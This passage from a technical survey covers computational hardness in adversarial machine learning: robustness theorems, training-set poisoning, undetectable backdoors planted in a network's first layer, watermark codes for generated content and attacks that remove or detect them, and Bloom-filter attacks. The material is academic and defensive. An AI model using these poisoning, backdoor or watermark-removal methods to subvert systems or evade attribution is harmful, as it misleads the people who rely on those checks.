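Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose efficient attackers beat some classifier at most 5% of the time, while unbounded attackers beat it 45% of the time. If examples are also easy to generate and distances easy to check, then one can generate hard instances of SAT.

The generator trains the classifier, draws a test input, and writes the statement "some input within b changes of the test input gets the wrong label" as a logical formula. At least 45% of these formulas are satisfiable, but an efficient algorithm can find satisfying assignments for at most 5%, because each such assignment describes an adversarial example.

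To widen the gap, the generator can combine 1,000 of the formulas into one that is satisfied by solving any 250 of them. About 450 have solutions, so the combined formula is almost certainly satisfiable, but an algorithm that worked on each formula separately would solve only about 50. An algorithm might do better by working on them together, so the proof first shows only that any such algorithm must fail noticeably often. Repeating the construction then makes its chance of success negligible. The theorem covers any gap of at least 1 divided by a polynomial.

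In Impagliazzo's terms, a gap would rule out Algorithmica and Heuristica. It might not rule out Pessiland, because the generator produces formulas without their solutions. Garg and colleagues also leave open whether computational robustness implies one-way functions. One-way functions are enough for an artificial task with a gap, and average-case hardness in NP is necessary for any task with a gap, so the exact requirement lies somewhere between the two.

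### When efficient attackers do as well as unbounded ones

Two members of the same team, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, had already found a large class of tasks in which computational hardness doesn't help the defender. Their polynomial-time attack finds adversarial examples when the input's n coordinates are drawn independently (a product distribution). The number of coordinates it changes grows only in proportion to √n.

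The attack builds on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. For example, a classifier might take random strings of 10,000 bits and be wrong on 1% of them. The errors might be the strings with at least 5,117 ones. Most strings have between 4,900 and 5,100 ones. A string with 5,000 ones is 117 bit changes away from an error, and 99% of strings are within about 233 changes. A theorem that Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 implies that no other error set of this size is harder to reach, so nearly every input is close to an error, whichever 1% of strings the classifier gets wrong.

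This shows that adversarial examples exist, but the attacker still has to find one. He goes through the bits in order. At each position, he keeps the bits he has already settled, fills in the rest at random many times, and measures how often the classifier errs. He changes the current bit if this noticeably raises the error rate or avoids a noticeable drop. In the example, changing a 0 to a 1 near the start raises the rate from 1% to about 1.05%. Once he has settled the last bit, no randomness is left, so the rate is either 0 or 1, and the theorem shows that it is usually 1.

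The attacker must be able to run the classifier and learn correct labels, but doesn't need to understand how the classifier works. A designer therefore gains nothing by hiding a hard problem inside it.

The first version of the attack needed a constant error rate. Omid Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody removed this restriction in *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2020). If the classifier has error rate ε, their algorithm succeeds on all but a fraction δ of inputs with

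$$O\!\left(\sqrt{n \,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}}\right)$$

changes. Up to a constant factor, this matches the number for which adversarial examples are guaranteed to exist. The error rate may be as small as 1 divided by any polynomial. They also extended the result to Gaussian data, with distance measured by adding up the absolute changes to all coordinates.

These attacks use a slightly different definition of success, in which the classifier must mislabel the altered input. The correct label for that input may differ from the original's. The two definitions can disagree for random bit strings, but Garg and colleagues note that they agree for images and speech, where small changes don't affect the correct label.

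The theorem doesn't cover the signature tasks because their inputs don't follow a product distribution. Once the public key is fixed, filling in the rest of an input at random would mean producing a message with a valid signature under that key, which is a forgery. The theorem also doesn't cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other, or the ℓ∞ distance, which is commonly used to let an attacker change every pixel by a tiny amount. In all these cases, this particular proof of an efficient attack doesn't apply, but a classifier may still be vulnerable.

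The theorem suits training sets better than photographs, because learning theory assumes that training examples are drawn independently. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used the same method with whole examples in place of bits. If a failure, such as misclassifying one particular face, occurs in a constant fraction of training runs on m examples, an attacker can make it almost certain by replacing on the order of √m examples with other correctly labelled ones. The attack takes polynomial time, but the attacker has to simulate many training runs for each decision, which would require far too much computation for a large model.

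### Detecting an attack and mitigating it

The signature classifier protects only against attackers who make few changes to an input. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, let the attacker submit any input. In their game, the defender publishes a model f, the attacker sends an input, and the defender responds.

A defence by detection may flag an input as adversarial, and the classifier f must be correct on every input the defence doesn't flag. A defence by mitigation may also process the input further and give a different answer from f. Neither kind is allowed to flag natural inputs more than rarely.

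For classification, each kind of defence can be turned into the other. A detector becomes a mitigator if it outputs f(x) whenever it doesn't flag x. A mitigator becomes a detector if it flags x whenever its own output differs from f(x). This works because each input has only one correct label and the mitigator's outputs are reliable, so when the two differ, f(x) is probably wrong.

This argument fails for generative tasks, such as answering a question in free text, because two different answers can both be correct. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection isn't. Each training example contains a new signature. A question at level ℓ contains a proof that its maker knows ℓ different signatures, and a correct answer is a proof of knowing at least ℓ + √ℓ. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so nobody can extract the signatures from them. Half of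 the natural questions are encrypted, which hides their level.

A model trained on 10,000 examples can't prove knowledge of many more signatures than that. But every answer is also a question at a higher level, so an attacker can keep feeding the model its own answers. After about 200 rounds, the attacker reaches a question the model can't answer and sends it encrypted. A detector can't distinguish this question from an easy one. A mitigator can draw on the order of a hundred fresh examples, combine their signatures with ones it kept from training, and compute an answer without decrypting the question. The proof assumes secure signatures, short zero-knowledge proofs and a special type of homomorphic encryption.

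Gluch and Goldwasser relate this to a 2025 finding by Zaremba and colleagues that reasoning models often resist attacks better when they compute for longer before answering. But the mitigator in the proof is a separate program that doesn't use the published model, so the theorem doesn't explain why longer reasoning would help.

### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

Attackers often find that an adversarial example made for one model also fools others. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, turned the extreme form of this into a definition. A transferable attack is an efficient method of generating inputs that look natural to every defender of a given size and that all of these defenders often get wrong, however they trained their models. They proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

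- a watermark, meaning a model together with secret test inputs that someone who copies the model can neither recognise nor answer correctly, although someone with enough resources to train from scratch can;
- a defence, meaning a model whose owner can tell when an attacker's inputs cause many errors;
- a transferable attack.

The proof describes a game in which one player chooses a circuit of size s to create a watermark and the other chooses a circuit of size s to remove it. Game theory shows that each player has a best random mixture of circuits. A mixture of about s circuits, up to logarithmic factors, does nearly as well, and a single circuit of size about s² can contain them all. Depending on which player has the advantage, one of these mixtures provides the watermark, the defence or the attack. The party creating the watermark or defence may therefore need about the square of its opponent's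 resources.

The latest version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, adds Struss as a third author and removes the watermark from the list. If the stronger party has this quadratic advantage, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, but whichever exists is guaranteed only for half of all input lengths.

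The guarantees are weak in practice. If a model can be trained to 1% error, the theorem guarantees either an attack or a defence. The attack makes all smaller defenders err at least 10% of the time. With the defence, the defender's model may still mislabel up to 25% of any smaller attacker's inputs. If it mislabels more, the defender must flag the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones, but the difference may be as small as 0.005 percentage points, which could take around a hundred million inputs to detect.

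Some defences need no hard problem. Suppose inputs are whole numbers, and the correct label is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 from there up. If the largest training example labelled 0 is 4,100 and the smallest labelled 1 is 4,200, the defender can flag every input between them and label all others correctly. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't cause an unflagged error, and with enough training data, natural inputs rarely fall in the gap. Głuch and colleagues prove a general version of this result for classes of rules with small VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of neural networks is usually far too large for the result to be useful.

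Transferable attacks also exist, at least for constructed tasks. Głuch and colleagues built the first using homomorphic encryption. The later paper's attack needs only public-key encryption, such as Regev's scheme based on learning with errors (LWE). Each natural input consists of a public key, a bit, and an encryption of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. The task is trivial to learn because a classifier can read the label from the unencrypted bit. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another random bit next to it. No efficient defender can distinguish these inputs from natural ones, or guess their labels with more than a negligible advantage over a coin flip.

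Gluch and Goldwasser modify any binary classification task by attaching an encryption of 0 to every natural input and defining the correct label as the original label, reversed if the attached ciphertext encrypts a 1. The labels of natural inputs don't change, but an attacker who attaches an encryption of a random bit defeats every efficient defender. Garg and colleagues made a classifier for an arbitrary task safe from small changes by attaching signatures, whereas attaching ciphertexts to the same task makes every classifier for it vulnerable to arbitrary inputs. Neither result shows whether hardness would favour the attacker or the defender in an unmodified task.

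A transferable attack requires some form of cryptographic hardness if the attacker is no more powerful than the defenders. A well-trained classifier makes at least twice as many errors on the attacker's inputs as on natural ones, so the two distributions must differ substantially, yet no efficient defender can tell them apart. In 1990 Oded Goldreich showed that such pairs of easy-to-generate distributions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. Głuch and colleagues can't conclude that pseudorandom generators exist, because generating the inputs may require real examples of the task. For instance, no one has a short program that generates natural photographs. Their two-way theorem also allows the attacker to be quadratically larger than the defenders, and such an attack need not imply any cryptography.

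## Which machine-learning components already rest on a hard problem?

Engineers choose the distribution of some random objects inside a machine-learning system, such as the matrix that compresses its inputs and the random bits that a text generator uses, although they cannot choose how photographs are distributed. They can draw these objects from a distribution on which a problem appears to be hard, just as a key generator draws an RSA modulus. Researchers have security proofs that rely on this hardness for random projections, watermarks on generated content and Bloom filters, which are compact summaries of a set.

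### Vectors that a random projection shrinks

Multiplying data by a random matrix is a common way to compress it. A matrix A with m rows and n columns of independent Gaussian numbers turns a list of n numbers into a list of m. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that random projections to fewer dimensions roughly preserve distances. For most vectors x, the length ‖Ax‖ is close to √m‖x‖, and this holds for a whole set of vectors at once if the set is at most exponentially large in m.

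The guarantee covers only data that don't depend on the matrix A. If A projects 1,000 dimensions down to 100, someone who knows A can solve Ax = 0, which is 100 equations in 1,000 unknowns, and find a nonzero vector that the projection maps to zero. Keeping A secret doesn't help for long, because Moritz Hardt and David Woodruff showed that an attacker who can query the projection can reconstruct the matrix.

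Real data have limited precision, however. A pixel value, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 255. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, therefore asked what happens if every entry of x must be a whole number between −B and B. Neither condition is enough alone, since an attacker could scale a solution of Ax = 0 down to meet the bound, or scale it up until rounding hardly matters. Together they give the contracting hypergrid vector problem, which is to find a nonzero x of this form with

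$$\|Ax\| < \kappa\,\sqrt{m}\,\|x\|.$$

An ordinary vector has κ close to 1, and a smaller κ means that A shrinks x more.

Suppose again that n = 1,000 and m = 100, and let B = 1, so that each entry is −1, 0 or 1. There are 3^1000 such vectors. For A to shrink one of them by a factor κ, all 100 entries of Ax have to be small, which has probability about κ^100 if we ignore constants. Solutions should therefore exist until κ reaches 3^(−10), or about 1/59,000. Known efficient algorithms stop near 0.3. In general, up to constants and logarithms, the two thresholds are

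$$\kappa_{\text{stat}} \approx (2B+1)^{-n/m}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{comp}} \approx \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

A simple algorithm reaches the second threshold by going through the columns of A and adding or subtracting each one, whichever leaves the running total shorter. In the example, a new column adds about 100 to the total's squared length, and choosing the better sign subtracts about 1.6 times the total's current length. The two effects balance at a length of about 63. Random signs would give about 316, so κ is about 0.2, including the constant. For larger B, the algorithm starts with entries of ±B, which make x long, and then uses smaller and smaller entries to shorten the total.

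### Evidence that better searches fail

Part of the evidence is geometric. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that when κ is somewhat below the algorithm's limit, the solutions have an overlap gap, meaning that for some number r and some angle, a random matrix almost never has r solutions in which every pair forms nearly that angle.

The gap makes online algorithms fail. Like the one above, these algorithms choose each entry of x before seeing the next column. Imagine r matrices that share their first t columns and are otherwise independent. An online algorithm makes the same first t choices on all of them. As t increases one column at a time from 0 to 1,000, its outputs gradually go from unrelated to identical, so for some t every pair forms roughly the forbidden angle. A version of the gap that covers solutions to different matrices then implies that the algorithm has failed on at least one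 of them. The proof also assumes that the length of x is nearly the same on every run, which is true of the known algorithm.

An overlap gap doesn't rule out every efficient algorithm. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) mentions systems of linear equations as an exception. Their solutions can be just as scattered, but Gaussian elimination still finds them. Low-degree predictions for planted problems have the same limitation.

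A reduction covers all efficient algorithms, and Bogdanov and colleagues have one from continuous LWE (CLWE), the problem of detecting a hidden periodic direction in Gaussian data. Treat the 1,000 columns of A as CLWE points. Each has a label, which is its product with a secret vector s, plus a small error, modulo 1. Now multiply each label by the matching entry of x and add up the results. Because the entries of x are whole numbers, reducing the labels modulo 1 does no damage, and the sum is

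$$\langle s, Ax\rangle + \langle e, x\rangle \pmod 1,$$

where e lists the errors. The first term is small because A shrinks x, and the second is small because the entries of x are bounded. The sum therefore lies close to a whole number. If the labels were random, it would be equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Anyone who could find x could therefore distinguish CLWE data from random data, and so solve worst-case problems on general lattices.

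The reduction works only when κ is well below 1/(B√n), which is about 0.03 in the example. Between 0.03 and 0.3, the evidence of hardness is the overlap gap and the failure of known algorithms. The reduction also doesn't cover B = 1 with a fixed ratio of n to m. If the ratio stays at 10 while n and m grow, 1/√n eventually falls below 3^(−10), where no solutions exist. For the result to be meaningful when B is constant, n has to grow faster than m log m.

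Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether lattice problems can account for the whole gap. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) gives some reason to hope they can, by proving nearly tight hardness for a closely related problem in which the entries of x are 1 or −1 and every entry of Ax must be small. This result also requires A to have many more columns than rows.

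### A hash that preserves distances

If the problem is hard, a designer can publish the matrix A. Bogdanov and colleagues use A to hash lists of n whole numbers from 0 to B. The hash multiplies the list by A/√m and rounds the result to a fine grid.

Suppose an attacker finds two inputs y and z whose hashes are closer than κ/2 times the distance between y and z. The entries of y − z are whole numbers between −B and B, and A shrinks this vector by more than the factor κ. The attacker has therefore solved the contracting hypergrid vector problem. In the other direction the proof needs no assumption, because with overwhelming probability the hash stretches no distance by more than a factor of 4√(n/m). So for every pair of inputs that an efficient attacker can find, the hash preserves their distance up to a total distortion of

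$$\xi = \frac{8}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}.$$

Elette Boyle, Rio LaVigne and Vinod Vaikuntanathan defined hashes with guarantees of this type in 2019. Such a hash is also collision-resistant, meaning that no efficient attacker can find two inputs with the same hash.

In the small example, the distortion is at least 80 even if no attack beats the known algorithm. Two different lists of 1,000 zeros and ones are between 1 and 32 apart, so the guarantee rules nothing out. It becomes useful for larger inputs, such as a greyscale image with a million pixels, hashed to 100,000 numbers. If κ is at the known algorithm's limit, again ignoring the constant, the distortion is about 20,000, while two images can be up to 255,000 apart. Two images that differ by one grey level in one pixel have hashes at most about 13 apart. An attacker can't find two images whose hashes are that close but that differ by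 much more than 20 grey levels in a typical pixel. By the paper's bound, the hash takes up less than half the space of the image.

This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything, but it concerns pixel values. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a large share of those values without changing anything a viewer cares about. Search engines and duplicate detectors therefore use embedding models, which turn texts or images into vectors so that inputs with similar meanings get similar vectors. Attackers have found unrelated inputs that such models map to almost the same vector.

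Bogdanov and colleagues propose a solution in two steps. First, an embedding without findable collisions would turn distance in meaning into Euclidean distance, using as many dimensions as necessary. Their hash would then compress the result. They built only the hash. I think the embedding is the harder step, since a trained network would have to compute it and the known attacks are on trained networks.

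### Trained layers on top of a random one

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the guarantee can survive several layers of training. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses the input and stays frozen during training.
- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink any distance by more than fixed factors.
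- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range.

Such a network has pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, but if lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. The later layers can't bring distant points close together, so two inputs with very close outputs must already have been close after the first layer. The difference between the two inputs is then a bounded integer vector that the random matrix shrinks by an unusual amount.

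The three researchers trained a network of this type on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Its random, frozen first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A linear classifier that used the network's output got about 89% of test pictures right, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. A network can therefore still learn usefully when its first layer is random and frozen.

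The second condition is restrictive, though. A layer that reduces the number of dimensions merges some distant points, so only the first layer may compress. This excludes an ordinary classifier, which must output only a few numbers, such as ten for ten types of clothing. Depth also weakens the bound. The network used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, so each layer could shrink distances a hundredfold in the worst case.

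The guarantee also concerns a failure in which a large change to the input has almost no effect on the output, the opposite of the adversarial examples discussed so far.

The paper also describes a way for trainers to prove that a network is theirs. The trainer generates the first matrix together with a secret vector z, which the matrix shrinks far more than any vector an efficient search could find. When m is much smaller than n, the matrix is statistically almost indistinguishable from an ordinary one. To claim the network, the trainer reveals z, and anyone can run the network on z and on the all-zero input to check that the outputs are nearly equal. Revealing z also lets anyone produce near-collisions by adding z to any input, so a trainer who wants to prove ownership repeatedly would use a zero-knowledge proof instead.

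Many activation functions allow very different inputs to produce the same output, and such inputs are sometimes easy to find. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies a single random layer whose inputs and outputs are all 1 or −1. If the activation function is constant above a low enough threshold, and there are few enough outputs, an efficient algorithm finds two very different inputs that push every unit past the threshold, so the outputs agree. For an activation that switches back and forth at many random thresholds, the paper proves that online algorithms almost never find very different inputs with the same output. The proof does not cover lattice-based or algebraic attacks. The team's 2025 paper had proposed a regular square wave as the activation, based on numerical evidence and non-rigorous physics methods.

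### Watermarks that look like chance

A company that runs a generative model may want to put a watermark in each text or image the model produces so that it can recognise the output later. These watermarks differ from those of Głuch and colleagues, which were secret test inputs for identifying a copied model.

Generative models use random bits. A diffusion image generator, for example, starts from Gaussian numbers and gradually turns this noise into a picture. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, proposed replacing the random bits with codewords that look random to anyone without a key. In an image generator, the codeword determines the sign of each starting number. The company running the generator can later estimate the starting numbers from the finished picture. It will get some signs wrong, so the codeword has to be recognisable despite errors.

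Their code works with sparse parity checks. The secret key is a list of small groups of positions, each containing t bits whose sum is even in every error-free codeword. The encoder picks a random codeword and flips a fraction η of its bits. A check then fails with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\eta)^t\big).$$

If t is 3 and η is 10%, a marked image would fail about 244 of 1,000 checks, while an unmarked image would fail about 500, plus or minus 16. Editing that flips another 10% of the bits at random would raise the marked image's count to about 369, which is still easy to recognise. If t were 10, the edited image would fail about 494 checks, and the company could no longer distinguish it from an unmarked one.

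Under the hardness assumptions, nobody can notice the mark without the key. In the public-key version, anyone may know the matrix G that generates the codewords. The planted XOR assumption is that the sparse checks planted in G are hard to find. Each bit of a codeword is a noisy linear equation in the encoder's random choices, so if learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, codewords look random even to someone who knows G. Any loss of quality that an efficient test could measure would reveal the watermark, so the watermark can't cause such a loss.

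According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), existing pseudorandom codes rest on a stronger form of learning parity with noise (LPN), which assumes subexponential hardness. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) describes the original assumptions as relatively strong and says that codes with only a secret key can rest on a weaker one, the existence of certain pseudorandom functions that read only a few input bits. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that if a model's normal output is a random string, any undetectable watermark that survives errors already turns the model's outputs into codewords of a pseudorandom code.

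Resistance to removal comes from the code's ability to correct errors, but anyone who changes enough of the output will erase the mark. The two goals also conflict, as the example with t = 10 shows. The checks stop working if t grows faster than log n, and an attacker can search for groups of t bits in time about n^t or less, so the security is at best quasi-polynomial, like that of planted clique.

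### Attacks on the watermark codes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, published what they describe as the first cryptanalysis of these codes. They studied Christ and Gunn's construction, which they consider the only practical one, and assumed the attacker has the public key.

One attack recovers part of the secret key by searching for sparse checks. The number of operations it needs grows with the number of ways to choose about t/2 positions out of n/2. For the published image scheme, it takes fewer than 2^46 operations, far below the 2^128 that cryptographers usually aim for. In the weakest settings, an attacker could detect a watermark with about 2^22 (four million) operations.

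Another attack exploits how the software generates keys. The software computes nearly every row of G by adding t − 1 rows from a small pool. If t is 3 or 4, so few sums are possible that some rows are bound to repeat, which makes the corresponding bits of every codeword correlated. Wang and colleagues found weak keys almost every time at these settings in the language-model scheme. They propose a revised key generator that makes weak keys much rarer.

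They also attack removal resistance. An attacker who flips bits at random sometimes corrects an existing error. If the attacker first works out which bits the encoder flipped, every further change can add an error, so fewer changes erase the mark. Finding those bits takes at most 2^75 operations in the language-model scheme for codewords of up to 2^17 bits, whatever the other settings. Reaching 128-bit security would require codewords of more than 2^24 bits, about 500 times the number of tokens in the longest language-model output that Wang and colleagues assume.

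These attacks show that the sizes which fit into a text or picture are too small for the LPN assumption to provide much security, though they don't refute the assumption itself. Language models also often give one next word nearly all the probability, which leaves little randomness for the watermark to replace. Wang and colleagues implemented the text scheme on DeepSeek and found that the original decoder couldn't detect the watermark at reasonable text quality. They are more optimistic about images.

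### Bloom filters under adaptive queries

A Bloom filter tests whether an item belongs to a set, using much less memory than the full list. Data engineers use them to skip documents they have already processed, and browsers have used them to check addresses against lists of malicious sites. The filter always returns "yes" for members, and also for a small fraction of other items, say 1%. A standard version starts with a row of zeros. It applies several hash functions to each member to get positions in the row and writes a 1 at each. It returns "yes" for a query if all of the query's positions contain a 1.

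The 1% false-positive rate holds only if queries don't depend on the filter's randomness. An attacker who knows the hash functions can record the positions checked for each "yes" answer, then look for new items that hash only to those positions. Every such item is a false positive, so the attacker can produce as many as they like.

In 2015 Moni Naor and Eylon Yogev defined security for this situation with a game. The attacker sends queries, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers, and then names a new item outside the set. The filter is secure if that item is a false positive with probability no higher than the original error rate. They proved that filters that save a meaningful amount of memory and are secure against efficient attackers exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

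To build a secure filter, the designer passes every item through a pseudorandom permutation with a secret key before storing it or looking it up. No efficient attacker can tell this permutation from a random rearrangement of the items, and it can be built from any one-way function. Whatever new item the attacker chooses, the filter effectively receives a random one, and earlier answers don't help the attacker. The filter needs extra memory only for the key.

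For the converse, suppose that one-way functions don't exist. Every efficiently computable function is then easy to invert. The attacker sends the filter many random queries, records the answers, and works backwards to an internal state that would have produced them. A state that agrees with the real filter on so many random queries will also agree with it on most other items. The attacker then uses this state to search for a false positive, which is probably one for the real filter too.

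Unlike the projection matrix, the filter's key has to stay secret. The proof therefore applies to a filter on a server that only answers queries, but not to one that users download together with its key.

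## Does computational hardness help the attacker or the defender?

In the signature tasks of Garg and colleagues, finding an adversarial example is computationally hard, which protects the defender. Hardness helps the attacker in other tasks, where the hard problem is training a robust classifier. Theorists began building such tasks in 2018, while trying to explain why every known image classifier had adversarial examples.

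### Tasks that no efficient learner can make robust

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible explanations, and later work added one more, about running time. The full list is:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but it takes too long to run.
- A fast robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too many training examples.
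- The examples are sufficient, but no efficient algorithm can find the classifier from them.
- An efficient training algorithm exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.

The usual evidence that robust classifiers exist is that people recognise slightly altered images with few errors. Bubeck and colleagues also proved a theorem suggesting that training data is not the bottleneck. Suppose a trainer has a list of candidate classifiers, at least one of them robust. The trainer can test each candidate by counting the training examples that a small change would make it mislabel. A bad candidate is so unlikely to pass by luck that the number of examples needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 2^1000 candidates, it is proportional to 1,000. But testing them one by one would take far too long, so computing time remains a possible bottleneck.

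Their first task shows that this can happen. The inputs are Gaussian in most directions, but a few hidden directions contain two well-separated groups of points, one for each label. The groups have nearly the same averages, variances and higher moments as a Gaussian, much like the hidden layers in continuous LWE (CLWE). Each input also has an extra coordinate that reveals the label. An ordinary learner uses that coordinate and is nearly always right, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change. A robust learner has to find the hidden directions. With unlimited time, it can find them from polynomially many examples, but a statistical-query algorithm, which uses only averages over the data, needs exponentially many queries.

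This doesn't rule out algorithms that use individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues found it reassuring that the known exceptions all involved linear equations over finite fields, since their own data are real numbers. This is less reassuring now that the LLL algorithm has solved the problem of flat hidden clusters, whose data are also real numbers.

### The second task

In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption. They used a pseudorandom generator with a trapdoor. Its user picks two large primes p and q, each leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4, and multiplies them to get N. The generator starts from a square modulo N and repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, always choosing the root that is itself a square. After each step it outputs 1 if the new number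 is odd and 0 if it is even.

For N = 77 = 7 × 11 and a starting number of 4, the first root is 9, because 81 leaves remainder 4. The next roots are 25, 16 and then 4 again, so the output is 1, 1, 0, 0. With large primes, the sequence takes far too long to repeat for anyone to notice. Taking these roots requires the factors of N. If the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, the output looks like coin flips to anyone without the factors, even if they know the starting number. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell squares modulo N from certain other numbers without factoring N.

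The task is to distinguish random strings from strings that consist of a seed, which determines the starting number, followed by the generator's output. Someone who knows p and q can recompute the output from the seed and compare it with the rest of the string. A polynomial-time learner that sees only examples can't do noticeably better than guessing. Here too, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes the task easy to learn when nobody attacks.

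Robust classifiers exist because the generator's outputs are so rare among all strings that a random string is almost never near one. A classifier could therefore, in principle, tolerate changes comparable in size to the inputs, far larger than in the first task. Bubeck and colleagues also considered the classifier efficient for anyone who knows the factors.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a problem with that last step. Someone who knows the factors can recognise an exact output, but if an attacker changes one bit of the seed, the recomputed output is useless. The classifier can try undoing every possible change, but a 10,000-bit string has about 170 billion possible three-bit changes. Nobody knows an efficient method for handling many changes, and finding one appears to be an open problem in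 number theory. Encoding the string with an error-correcting code avoids the problem.

### Tasks from one-way functions and from LPN

Degwekar and colleagues then built a task that needs only one-way functions, which give pseudorandom functions F_k, each with a secret key k. To make an example with label 0, the data source picks a random x, attaches the bit F_k(x), and encodes both with an error-correcting code. For label 1, it attaches the opposite bit instead. In both cases, it then writes the label in front of the encoded string.

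A learner can read the label directly. If an attacker erases the label, the learner has to predict F_k(x), which is infeasible without the key. But a short program with the key built in can decode the string, compute F_k(x) and check the attached bit. This program is right even if the attacker changes an eighth of the bits.

Their other task uses learning parity with noise (LPN) and doesn't need a label written on each input. The data source picks a random linear code, a set of bit strings in which the sum of any two members modulo 2 is also a member. Strings from the code have label 0, and strings from the code with every bit flipped have label 1. A learner can easily tell the two classes apart with Gaussian elimination, and can make new examples of a class by adding any three it already has. But if an attacker flips a few random bits in each string, telling the classes apart becomes an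 LPN problem.

Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits and the attacker changes ten of them. The trapdoor is a list of sparse checks, each covering about 100 positions. A check on an odd number of positions gives an even sum for strings in the code and an odd sum for flipped strings. Each position appears in about 1% of the checks, so ten changes spoil at most about 10% of them, and the majority still gives the right label. (These numbers ignore constants.) A classifier with unlimited computing power could tolerate about 1,000 changes, so the trapdoor gives much less robustness than the data would allow.

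The sparse checks must be planted undetectably, which requires the low-noise version of LPN used for public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues consider this task the more natural of the two because people studied noisy codewords long before adversarial examples. They also show that for some tasks even knowing a secret wouldn't help, because every robust classifier takes too long to run. That result needs only a function that is hard to compute on average.

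### The win-win argument

All of these tasks are artificial. Degwekar and colleagues asked whether image recognition could have the same problem, and found that if it did, one could use it to build cryptography.

Suppose an efficient robust classifier exists for some task, but no efficient learner can find one. If an attacker alters many examples of each class, the robust classifier will still label nearly all of them correctly, so the two distributions of altered examples barely overlap. But no efficient algorithm that learns from examples can tell them apart. If the examples are easy to generate, such a pair of distributions gives a one-way function. With some further conditions on the task, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption.

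It would be very surprising if a natural task, such as classifying photographs of cats, yielded an encryption scheme. Degwekar and colleagues therefore optimistically suggest that wherever a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can find it, but researchers haven't discovered that algorithm yet.

However, the argument needs a stronger failure than anyone has observed in image classifiers. It assumes a single efficient attacker whose altered examples reduce every efficiently trained classifier to guessing. Real attackers usually tailor their changes to one model, and a different model may classify the same images correctly. If every trained model were vulnerable, but each to its own attack, this argument wouldn't give a one-way function. The argument also requires examples that are easy to generate, which is a problem for photographs, as it was for the transferable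 attacks of Głuch and colleagues.

### How much the attacker may change

Sometimes the defender lacks information rather than computing time. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) studied one of the simplest types of rule, which answers "yes" when certain input bits are all 1. Suppose inputs are random strings of 1,000 bits and the rule depends on 60 of them. The answer is "yes" for about one input in 10^18, so the training data will contain only "no" answers. A rule that depends on a different 60 bits would produce the same data.

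An attacker who may flip 40 bits can nearly always set all 60 relevant bits to 1, because about half of them are 1 already. The correct answer is then "yes" under the first rule and almost certainly "no" under the second, and the learner cannot determine which rule applies, even with more computing time.

If the attacker may flip only five bits, he can almost never turn an input into a "yes" for such a long rule, so the learner can safely always answer "no". He can still do so for short rules, but the learner can identify those from the training data. A rule that depends on ten bits gives "yes" once in 1,024 inputs, so 20,000 examples contain about 20 "yes" answers, enough to show which bits matter. In general, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that robust learning of these rules is possible with polynomially many examples if the number of bits the attacker may flip grows at most in proportion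 to log n, and impossible for uniformly random inputs if it grows any faster.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn that few examples are enough, because the two papers count errors differently. Bubeck and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the original input's label, while Gourdeau and colleagues compare it with the correct label of the altered input, which may be impossible to infer from the training data.

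If the distribution of inputs is unrestricted, robust learning can be impossible even when the attacker changes only one bit. Suppose the first two bits agree in every example and the label copies one of them. The data can't show which one, so if an attacker flips either bit, the classifier can only guess the label. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that every nontrivial class of rules has this problem for some distribution. A learner that could choose inputs and request their labels would avoid it in this example. For other tasks, such queries don't help, provided that some PAC-learning problem is hard even with queries.

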